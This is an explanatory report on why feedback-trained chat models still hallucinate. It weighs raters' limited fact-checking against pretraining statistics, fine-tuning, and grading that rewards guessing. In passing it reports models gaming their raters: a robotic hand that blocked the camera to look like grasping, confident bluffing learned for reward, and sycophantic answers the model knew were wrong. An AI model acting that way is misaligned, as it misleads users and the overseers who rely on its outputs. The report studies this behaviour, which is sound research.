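# Hallucination in feedback-trained language models and raters' ability to check facts

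## Hallucination and training on human feedback

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training has used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark the answers they prefer and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those.

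People generally prefer true answers to false ones, so training a model on their preferences should make it more truthful, and it largely has. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But the best systems still hallucinate, in the same fluent, confident prose as their correct answers. Researchers disagree about why, and their disagreement centers on the details of how developers train these models.

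### What counts as a hallucination

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and the model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A careful reader could reject Claude's answer from its initials alone, which do not spell PGGB. The other two answers fit the letters, so a reader would have to know the right expansion or look it up to tell that they are wrong.

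A hallucination differs from a lie because it requires neither a belief that the statement is false nor an intent to deceive. The model may contain nothing that represents the true expansion of PGGB, for example. The distinction is not entirely clear, however. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student who bluffs in a written exam by giving an answer they have little confidence in. They also cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is accurate. Some hallucinations may therefore be closer to bluffs than to innocent mistakes, and the definition does not rule this out.

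Reasoning errors are harder to separate from hallucination. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials, although the word has one. The model needed no outside fact to answer correctly. It probably failed because language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of several letters, and so have limited information about spelling. Kalai and colleagues classify such errors as hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt. The difference matters for training on feedback because anyone can check the answer by counting the letters, whereas a false date or title has to be looked up. A related distinction is between false additions to a text that the user supplied (closed-domain hallucination) and false claims about the world (open-domain hallucination).

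An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and treats errors as worse than abstentions. Models often fail to abstain even when the user invites them to. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate but would be useless, so a low hallucination count does not by itself show that a model is good.

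### The stages of training, and where truth comes in

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text $x$ from the training data. DeepSeek trained the larger of its two 2026 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The quantity that training minimises does not measure whether a text is true. A sentence from an encyclopedia and a sentence from a hoax count equally, and as OpenAI points out, no statement comes with a label marking it true or false. The model still learns well-known facts, such as the names of capital cities, because writers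 repeat them far more often than they repeat any particular error about them.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training data. This example comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, which developers collectively call post-training.

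In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and train the predictor to imitate them, so that it answers users. OpenAI's (2022) launch post for ChatGPT describes how human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. At this stage, the only information about truth comes from what the trainers knew or looked up. Their examples don't show which facts the model has already learned. They also contain only answers to copy, so the training never marks any of the model's own false statements as false.

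Next the developers collect comparisons. OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked out a message that the model had written, had the model produce several alternatives, and asked the trainers to rank them. Whoever judges answers for training is a rater, whether that is a person or an AI model standing in for one. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the feedback on an example as

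$$y = f(\mathcal{H}, x, \epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the human, $x$ is the example on show and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The state of the world is not among the inputs. It can affect the feedback only through the example itself and through what the rater already knows, works out or checks.

Human raters are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' judgments and gives each answer a score. In the usual form, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

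$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen, and an answer with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. This adds no new evidence about truth, although the reward model is usually a pretrained language model and retains what it learned from text. Other raters' choices can offset one careless rater's mistakes, but not a mistake that most raters share. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from human approval and not from any record of what was in fact good, so a model can exploit the difference between the two.

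The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for ChatGPT, Proximal Policy Optimization) shifts the chat model towards answers that score higher. The algorithm maximises the average score plus a term that typically penalises drifting too far from the starting model. OpenAI repeated the process several times. This is the first stage at which the model can be penalised for a false statement it generated itself, but that depends entirely on how the reward model scores the answer. If raters approved of confident, specific answers because they missed the errors, the reward model will tend to score such answers highly, and reinforcement learning will make the chat model produce more of them.

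### Raters that are not people

That was the standard method in 2022, and developers have since changed who or what does the judging. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback beside two newer forms. One uses verifiable rewards, where a program compares the model's answer with a known solution, mostly in mathematics and coding. The other uses rubrics, where a language model assesses the answer against explicit criteria, one at a time. An answer key is a stored correct answer or an automatic test that a program can use to score a reply without human judgment.

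DeepSeek reduced its reliance on human annotation in its 2026 models. It used rule-based checks or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, it stopped using the conventional reward model, which needs a great deal of human annotation. Instead, the model grades its own answers against a rubric, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train both its grading and its writing. The company reports that this required only a minimal set of human annotations.

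Other developers combine these training methods differently. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) follows the open model OLMo-2 through each stage of its training: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, a method that learns directly from ranked pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model whose developers used programs to grade mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and trained an AI judge for tasks that programs could not grade. They compared the judge with labels from other models but did not validate it against the preferences of human speakers of Indian languages. The judge never saw the model's hidden reasoning, so its score did not directly assess that reasoning. When the developers rewarded short reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score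 rose.

People still provide feedback for training, but one can no longer assume that a person made every judgment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that it still engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training.

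An answer key provides a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on a rater's knowledge, which no earlier stage does, but only for questions that have a key. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a program can check, and preference-based reward models as broadly applicable but sometimes opaque. An AI rater without a key or a search tool is less able to check facts. If the same network writes and judges, it lacks the same facts in both roles, although it may notice a contradiction on a second reading. Earlier research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that AI judges score text more generously than human raters do when the AI judges find it easy to predict. Plausible falsehoods tend to be easy to predict, so AI judges may score them too highly.

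### Three obstacles named at ChatGPT's launch

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its launch post listed false answers first among the model's limitations. The post gave three reasons, in one sentence, that the problem was hard to fix. That sentence is the earliest compact statement of what researchers now treat as competing explanations.

OpenAI's 2022 announcement of ChatGPT said that incorrect answers were hard to fix partly because there was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning. The reward came from a model trained on human trainers' rankings of answers, so training favoured true answers only as far as those rankings did. This is an early form of the view that blames hallucination on raters' limited ability to check facts. Since then, answer keys have supplied a source of truth for some kinds of question.

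OpenAI's next reason was that a model trained to hold back when it is unsure also declines questions that it would have answered correctly. Better raters would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the model's imperfect ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. According to the same post, ChatGPT might respond that it does not know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording. As long as abstentions are this unreliable, developers must decide how many good answers to give up to prevent a bad one. Much depends on how much credit they give an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues later argued that the standard tests give it none and so reward guessing.

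The remaining obstacle arises in supervised fine-tuning, before raters compare any answers. The ideal answer depends on what the model learned in pretraining, but the example reflects what the human trainer knows. If a trainer looks up an obscure politician's date of birth and writes it as the model answer, the example teaches the model to recall a fact only if the date was learned in pretraining. Otherwise, it teaches the model to state a precise date without any basis. A trainer who doesn't know the date and writes "I don't know" can also teach the model to withhold an answer it could have given.

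OpenAI's sentence leaves out pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes models towards false statements even when every training text is true, so the later stages would have to remove errors as well as avoid adding them. OpenAI, which built the system, also listed the difficulties without giving measurements of how much each one contributed.

OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in untruthful outputs and published an example of progress. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, the older model InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. Both models had been trained with RLHF, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Almost any rater would also catch InstructGPT's mistake, but the same is not true of a wrong expansion of PGGB.

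How much of the remaining hallucination is due to raters being unable to tell false answers from true ones, and how much would persist even with perfect raters because it comes from pretraining, from demonstrations that include facts the model doesn't know, or from grading that rewards guessing? On one account, RLHF has worked because people could judge the outputs of models less capable than themselves. If raters' limits explain the remaining hallucination, it may be an early case of people losing that advantage.

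## The argument that raters' limits explain hallucination

The claim that hallucination comes from raters' limits can stand alone, or it can form part of a longer argument about why human feedback has worked at all. The longer argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Training on human feedback instils the qualities that raters can judge.
2. Raters often cannot tell a false claim from a true one.
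3. Models still hallucinate after feedback training.
4. Premise 2 is the main reason for premise 3.
5. So RLHF succeeded elsewhere because raters had the advantage over the model.

Premise 5 is the evaluator-advantage explanation. If it is right, RLHF should work less well as models overtake their raters.

Different people hold different parts of the argument. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also said that raters may lack the information to verify a statement, so he accepts something like premises 1 and 2. It is less clear that he accepts premise 4, because he also attributed hallucination to fine-tuning the model on answers it does not know. *The Polite Liar* (2025) comes closer to premise 4. It argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer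 over a hedged, accurate one, and that the model therefore learns to assert things by default.

Some people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, support premise 5. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that overseeing systems less smart than humans "should not be that hard", because a person can read what the system did, decide whether it was acceptable and correct it. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thought current models were still within that range. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes alignment as still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. Neither essay uses hallucination as evidence, so the step from premise 4 to premise 5 needs a separate argument.

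### Whether models learn only what raters can judge

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), calls the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people. Taken strictly, this would mean that feedback cannot make a model truthful about anything its raters cannot judge. But models generalise, so a model that raters correct on well-known facts might also become more careful about obscure ones. In that case, premise 1 is too strong.

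In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes a relevant experiment at OpenAI. Researchers trained a small model on half of a dataset with correct labels, then had it label the other half. They trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger model did better than the small one on a range of language tasks, sometimes by a good margin, but hardly improved on it at reward modelling. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models smarter than their raters.

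Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, so the result leaves premise 1 fairly well supported. The evidence is indirect, because the teacher was a small model and, as Leike notes, people differ from small models. Generalisation could also make hallucination worse, because raters rightly reward confident answers to easy questions, and the model may carry that confidence over to questions it cannot answer.

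### Three meanings of "cannot check"

Leike says in the same talk that people hired to look at chatbot responses can usually tell whether a response is good. Whether premise 2 is true depends on which claims it covers and on the meaning of "cannot", which has at least three readings.

On one reading, raters miss some false claims because they lack the knowledge to recognise them. Contractors for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, rated answers from Google's Gemini and could at first skip questions far outside their expertise, such as niche cardiology questions. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, Google then changed the guidelines so that contractors could no longer skip prompts requiring specialised knowledge. A rater with no medical training may read a false claim about heart disease carefully and still have no reason to doubt it.

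Another version of the argument is that the rater could find the answer but lacks the time to check it. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a newspaper report about a Gemini rater whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words, sometimes more. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* quotes another Google rater, who spoke of "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

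Raters may also miss errors because nobody asked them to check facts thoroughly. According to Fortune (2023), raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, were instructed to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a quick web search. The guidelines added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." A rater could therefore approve a wrong date while following the instructions correctly.

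All of these reports concern a single company, and several rest on contractors' complaints. Still, they describe quite different problems. A company can change its instructions in an afternoon, pay raters to spend more time, and often hire a specialist such as a cardiologist. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction, classing mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable within RLHF, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental. They add that companies often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners.

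Some evidence suggests that carelessness accounts for a fair share of missed errors. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike discusses an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws when a model helped them by writing criticisms. The task was not hard for humans, and the model was not superhuman at it. Leike wondered whether the raters "aren't actually that careful". People could recognise at least some of those flaws once a criticism drew their attention to them. Premise 2 is therefore most secure as the claim that raters often *do not* tell false claims from true ones. Premise 5 depends on the stronger claim that they cannot, which has less support.

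### Whether raters' limits are the main cause

Few would deny premise 3, but it is vague. Hallucination has become rarer, though some remains. A cause large enough to explain the remaining errors need not have been the main cause of hallucination before training, and those errors may be ones that feedback was never well suited to removing.

Rival explanations challenge premise 4. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining, where it arises as ordinary classification error, and to tests that reward guessing. On this view, even with perfect raters, the model would still present guesses as fact if wrong answers were penalized no more than abstentions.

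Other evidence suggests that some of the damage occurs before raters compare anything. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, before and after the stages of post-training. The models had to pick the correct answer from four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across models and training algorithms, and most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning. Choosing from a list is easier than answering freely, so this does not measure hallucination in conversation, but it is evidence against raters' judgments being the main cause.

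Raters may also reward the wrong answers for reasons unrelated to their ability to check facts. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added emphasis on certainty 0.82, and statements expressing doubt −1.86. Human raters also disliked doubt, though they had no particular liking for emphatic certainty. Raters could dislike doubt even when they can check the facts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another cause of hallucination, in which feedback training teaches models to agree with users, sometimes by choosing an answer that the model has already identified as wrong.

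There is a theoretical objection too. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, analyse a rater who compares two answers to the same question. One system has the correct answer, the other has no information, and each wants only to be chosen. The correct answer is a number somewhere between −1 and 1, and the rater has an estimate of it that may be off by as much as $\bar{\varepsilon}$. The rater can therefore rule out answers that are too far from the estimate, and nothing more. In the equilibrium that is best for the rater, the informed system tells the truth, and the rater picks it with probability

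$$1 - \frac{\bar{\varepsilon}}{2} + \frac{\bar{\varepsilon}^2}{6}.$$

With $\bar{\varepsilon} = 0.5$ this is about 79%, and with $\bar{\varepsilon} = 1$, the vaguest estimate the basic model allows, still two-thirds. So a poorly informed rater can, in principle, keep an informed system's answers truthful. All the hallucinations come from the uninformed system, which makes up answers spread out in the same way as true ones.

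Two features of the model limit how far its result applies to chatbots. First, when both answers look plausible, the rater has to favour the more unusual one, because otherwise systems drift towards whatever the rater already expects. It's doubtful that real raters follow this rule. Second, the uninformed system has no way to say that it does not know, so it hallucinates by construction. The result still weakens the idea that poor checking alone is enough to make a knowledgeable system say false things, but it leaves open whether poor checking prevents an uninformed one from learning to abstain.

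### From raters' limits to raters' advantage

Even if premise 4 is true and models hallucinate mainly because raters miss false claims, premise 5 does not follow. Premise 5 requires that raters succeeded in other areas because they were more capable than the model, but premise 4 is about whether raters check claims. Raters may leave a claim unchecked even when the model is far less capable than they are.

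Leike argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and offers academic reviewing as one example. A few reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours in total judging a paper that took over 1,000 hours to write, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions. But Leike lists nutritional supplements as an exception, because buyers cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without laboratory equipment. The manufacturer does not have to be cleverer than the buyer to sell a worthless pill. Similarly, a chatbot does not have to be cleverer than a rater for the rater to miss a false date in its answer.

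Casper and colleagues mention a case with an even weaker model. People gave feedback on a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object, but they saw only two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. The raters were misled because they lacked a second camera angle, not because the system had overtaken them in ability.

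Raters can miss false statements even when they have a good view of the evidence. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied an open model that writes descriptions of images and, at 8 billion parameters, is very small by current standards. They trained it by reinforcement learning on questions with an answer key, and its accuracy on their test questions rose from about 61% to 77%. Ten participants looked at images alongside false sentences that the model had written about them, 100 for each version of the model. They recognised 70% of the false sentences written before the training, but only 60% of those written after it.

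A supporter of premise 5 could point to that fall, since detection got worse as the model got better. A simpler possible explanation is that training removed more of the obvious errors, so those that remained were harder to notice. Training removed about 58% of the model's errors on test questions where people easily spot a false claim, compared with about 36% on questions where people tend to miss it. Participants were also already missing three in ten errors before this training began, when the model was at its weakest. The study is small, but it is a reasonably clear case of verification failure, in which a rater approves a false answer without finding the error, even though the model is not generally better than the rater.

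The history of chat models doesn't fit premise 5 very well either. Models have grown much more capable since ChatGPT's launch, yet they hallucinate less. If raters' lost advantage were the main cause of hallucination, we would expect the opposite. The best reply is that raters' advantage varies by subject. Even early models had absorbed more obscure facts than any one rater knows, so raters may never have had an advantage there. This reply is plausible, but it changes the explanation considerably, because hallucination would then depend much less on a model's overall capability than on whether raters can check a particular kind of claim.

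It is also unclear how far human feedback has succeeded. Leike counts InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, as a striking success because training with human feedback raised its preference scores as much as making the model over 100 times larger would have. But those scores come from human raters. If raters miss errors during training, similar raters will probably miss them during the evaluation, and the measured success will include some answers that only look good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes the success more directly, arguing that current systems often pursue apparent task success, through a mixture of motivations that performed well in training. If that is right, there is less success for the evaluator-advantage explanation to account for.

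### A small model of when guessing pays

The model in this subsection was made for this report and is only an illustration. It shows how the effect of poor checking differs from the effect of bad scoring.

Suppose a chat model is asked a question and gives its answer a probability $p$ of being correct. A correct answer scores 1. A false answer also scores 1 if the rater fails to notice the error, and scores $-L$ if the rater notices it. An abstention scores 0. The detection rate $d$ is the share of false answers that the rater recognises as false. The average score for answering is then

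$$p + (1-p)\big[(1-d) - dL\big] = 1 - (1-p)\,d\,(1+L).$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{d(1+L)}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, answering always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. If it is zero, answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. The table shows, for three penalties, the confidence above which answering is better.

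| Penalty for a noticed error | Rater notices all errors ($d=1$) | Half ($d=0.5$) | A quarter ($d=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L=0$ | always answer | always answer | always answer |
| $L=3$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 (always answer) |
| $L=15$ | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

With a penalty of 3 and perfect checking, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If the rater catches half of the errors, that threshold falls to 50%, and if the rater catches a quarter, the model should answer however unsure it is. Premise 4 describes this effect. But in the top row, the model should always answer even with a perfect rater, because a noticed error scores no worse than an abstention. Poor checking and bad scoring are therefore separate causes, so fixing one does not fix the other.

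Under all three readings of "cannot check", raters' limits lower $d$. If raters tried to check half of the false claims they saw, had time to finish 70% of those checks, and understood the evidence in 70% of the checks they finished, they would catch $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.7$, or about 25%, of the errors. None of the three figures looks disastrous, but together they lower $d$ enough that, with a penalty of 3, guessing is always the better strategy.

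Scoring problems can look like checking problems. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an example in which an AI judge scored a response containing a factual error below a fully correct one. When the researchers corrected the error, the judge raised the response's score by only 0.1, apparently because it gave more weight to coverage than to accuracy. A better search tool would do little for such a judge, which in terms of the model needs a larger $L$.

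Developers can make up for careless raters by raising the penalty, but only up to a point, because raters also reject true claims by mistake. In the bottom row of the table, a penalty of 15 with a rater who catches a quarter of errors produces the same threshold as a penalty of 3 with a perfect rater. If the careless rater also rejects 5% of correct answers, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. If the rater rejects 10%, the average score for even a certain and correct answer is negative, and the model does best by never answering.

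The dislike of doubt described above can lower the threshold even when raters catch every error. If they give an abstention −1 instead of 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Missing half of all errors produces the same drop.

Among other simplifications, the model treats scores as fixed amounts, whereas most raters only rank answers, and it assumes that the chat model's confidence is accurate. It also uses a single detection rate, although some errors are much easier to spot than others. Letting that rate vary makes the problem worse. With a penalty of 3, an error that raters catch nine times in ten scores −2.6 on average, and one that they catch one time in ten scores 0.6. Training would therefore discourage the first kind of error and encourage the second.

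### What each explanation predicts

Several causes can produce the same confident falsehood, so telling them apart requires changing the training conditions and seeing which errors disappear. The table below shows what should happen under four changes. Each row assumes that the named cause acts alone and that developers retrain the model after the change. "Source text supplied" means both the model and the rater have a document containing the answer.

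The source-text column is the least useful for choosing between explanations because they all predict some improvement when the source text is provided. Raters can compare the answer with the document, and the model no longer has to recall the fact. Removing unknown answers from the fine-tuning data is a better test. Giving raters evidence also distinguishes poor checking from bad scoring, as long as the penalty for errors stays the same.

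The results so far are mixed. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also tested an automatic reward that compares answers with retrieved documents, and the trained model made fewer factual errors without losing relevant detail. The raters' limits explanation predicts this, but a model with gaps left over from pretraining could also improve under such a reward by learning to leave out doubtful claims. Training with answer keys made Pang and colleagues' image model more accurate, but *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more hallucination in models after large-scale reinforcement learning and suggested that rewards based only on the final answer were the cause.

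| If the cause is... | Raters get evidence | Source text supplied | Answer key replaces the rater | Unknown answers leave the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters missing false claims | Large fall in hallucination | Large fall, since raters can compare answer and text | Large fall on questions that have a key, if errors cost more than abstentions | Little change |
| Errors from pretraining | Gaps in knowledge remain; a fall only if the model learns to abstain | Large fall, since the model need not recall the fact | Gaps remain on questions outside the training set; a fall only if the model learns to abstain | Little change |
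| Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know | Partial fall, if later feedback corrects the habit of guessing | Fall where the text contains the answer | Partial fall, if the key penalises guesses | Large fall |
| Grading that pays for guessing | Little change while errors and abstentions score the same | Fewer occasions to guess, but guessing continues where the text is silent | No fall in guessing, and possibly a rise, if errors and abstentions both score 0 | Little change |

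## Why false statements appear before any feedback training

A language model that has only been pretrained already states falsehoods, even though nobody has rated its answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace this to the difference between predicting text and asserting it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write such sentences. But if the same program writes its own sentences, it will report particular people eating particular lunches, and nearly all of those reports will be false. A good predictor has to assign some probability to true statements it has never read, and it often cannot distinguish them from false statements of the same form.

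Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to cover prompts and abstentions, and tied hallucination to a much older subject, errors in classification.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues show that, for a model that has learned to imitate its training text, writing a true sentence is harder than judging whether a given sentence is true. Writing looks easier because a writer can stick to what they know.

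Suppose a set of plausible statements consists of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$, and the training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The model learns its own distribution, $\hat{p}$. The model's error rate, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$, is the probability that it generates an error.

The Is-It-Valid problem is a test with two possible answers, valid or not. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model itself serves as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, is the share of the test that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is then

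$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The first correction term compares the number of valid statements with the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other term, $\delta$, concerns calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Here $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$ is the gap between how often the model generates statements in $\mathcal{A}$, the set it accepts, and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

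Suppose, for example, that a town has 1,000 people and the training distribution mentions each person's birthday equally often, but only 800 of the birthdays appear in the model's training text. The model gives each of those 800 true statements a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. The threshold is one divided by the 364,000 possible errors, so each guess, at 1/365,000, falls just below it. The model therefore rejects 200 true statements, which make up 10% of the test, and classifies everything else correctly. Both the model and the training distribution give the 800 known birthdays a total probability of 80%, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 20% minus 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual rate is 19.9%, because it occasionally guesses right.

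This model could avoid every error by mentioning only the 800 birthdays it has learned. But it would then give a probability of 100% to statements that make up 80% of the distribution, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. The theorem allows a model to make no errors, but such a model cannot be calibrated in this sense.

### Why the bound holds

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is accepting a false statement. Each false statement has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so each of these mistakes adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

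The argument is less direct when the model rejects a true statement. In the town, the rejected true statements make up 10% of the test. Only half of the test comes from the training distribution, so they make up 20% of that distribution. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold also make up 20% of its output. True statements can fill very little of that 20%, since there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be false. Adding the two cases, and allowing for imperfect calibration, gives the bound.

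The remaining step is to show that pretraining makes $\delta$ small. Imagine multiplying the probability of every accepted statement by a factor $s$, then rescaling so that all the probabilities still sum to one. A short calculation gives

$$\left|\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1} = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})| = \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, the quantity that pretraining minimises. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would reduce the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should learn it. The same pressure that improves prediction therefore keeps the model guessing at birthdays it has never read.

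### Facts that appear only once

The bound becomes more concrete for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as birthdays. To estimate how much the training text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this share approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions would be of people who have not appeared at all.

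The model can't do better than chance on people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues explain in their proof that training cannot depend on a birthday the text never mentions, so the date can be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. Whichever dates the model accepts, its expected misclassification rate on each of these people is one half. Doubling that rate gives one, so the whole missing share is counted as errors.

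In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This minimum is an approximation for large datasets. The full theorem lowers it by the model's calibration error $\delta$, by about half a percentage point for chance, and by a sampling term of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million.

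Kalai and colleagues also prove that calibration need not cause many more errors than this. A model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the rest can be perfectly calibrated with an error rate of about the singleton rate or slightly less.

### What the theorem assumes

The result assumes error-free training data, so cleaning the data would not be enough to prevent false statements. Because real training text does contain errors, one would expect more false statements than the bound requires.

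The result assumes that facts are arbitrary, which narrows it considerably. Country capitals have a singleton rate close to zero, so the bound doesn't imply any errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get arithmetic wrong. Kalai and Vempala also find no clear statistical argument for closed-domain hallucination, since one can compare each statement with the supplied text and discard the false ones.

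Models still make mistakes on facts that recur or follow rules, including inventing references, and Kalai and colleagues attribute these mistakes to poor models. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the two before it, so it cannot use earlier context to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", however much text it is trained on. DeepSeek-V3's failure to count letters is another example. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

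Missing knowledge also does not account for every wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. Many of the errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations from pretraining override the less familiar detail, as when a model picks Einstein although the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. All of these models had been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment does not establish when the problem began.

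Calibration is the assumption that matters most for later training, because developers can give it up. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that readers should not take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

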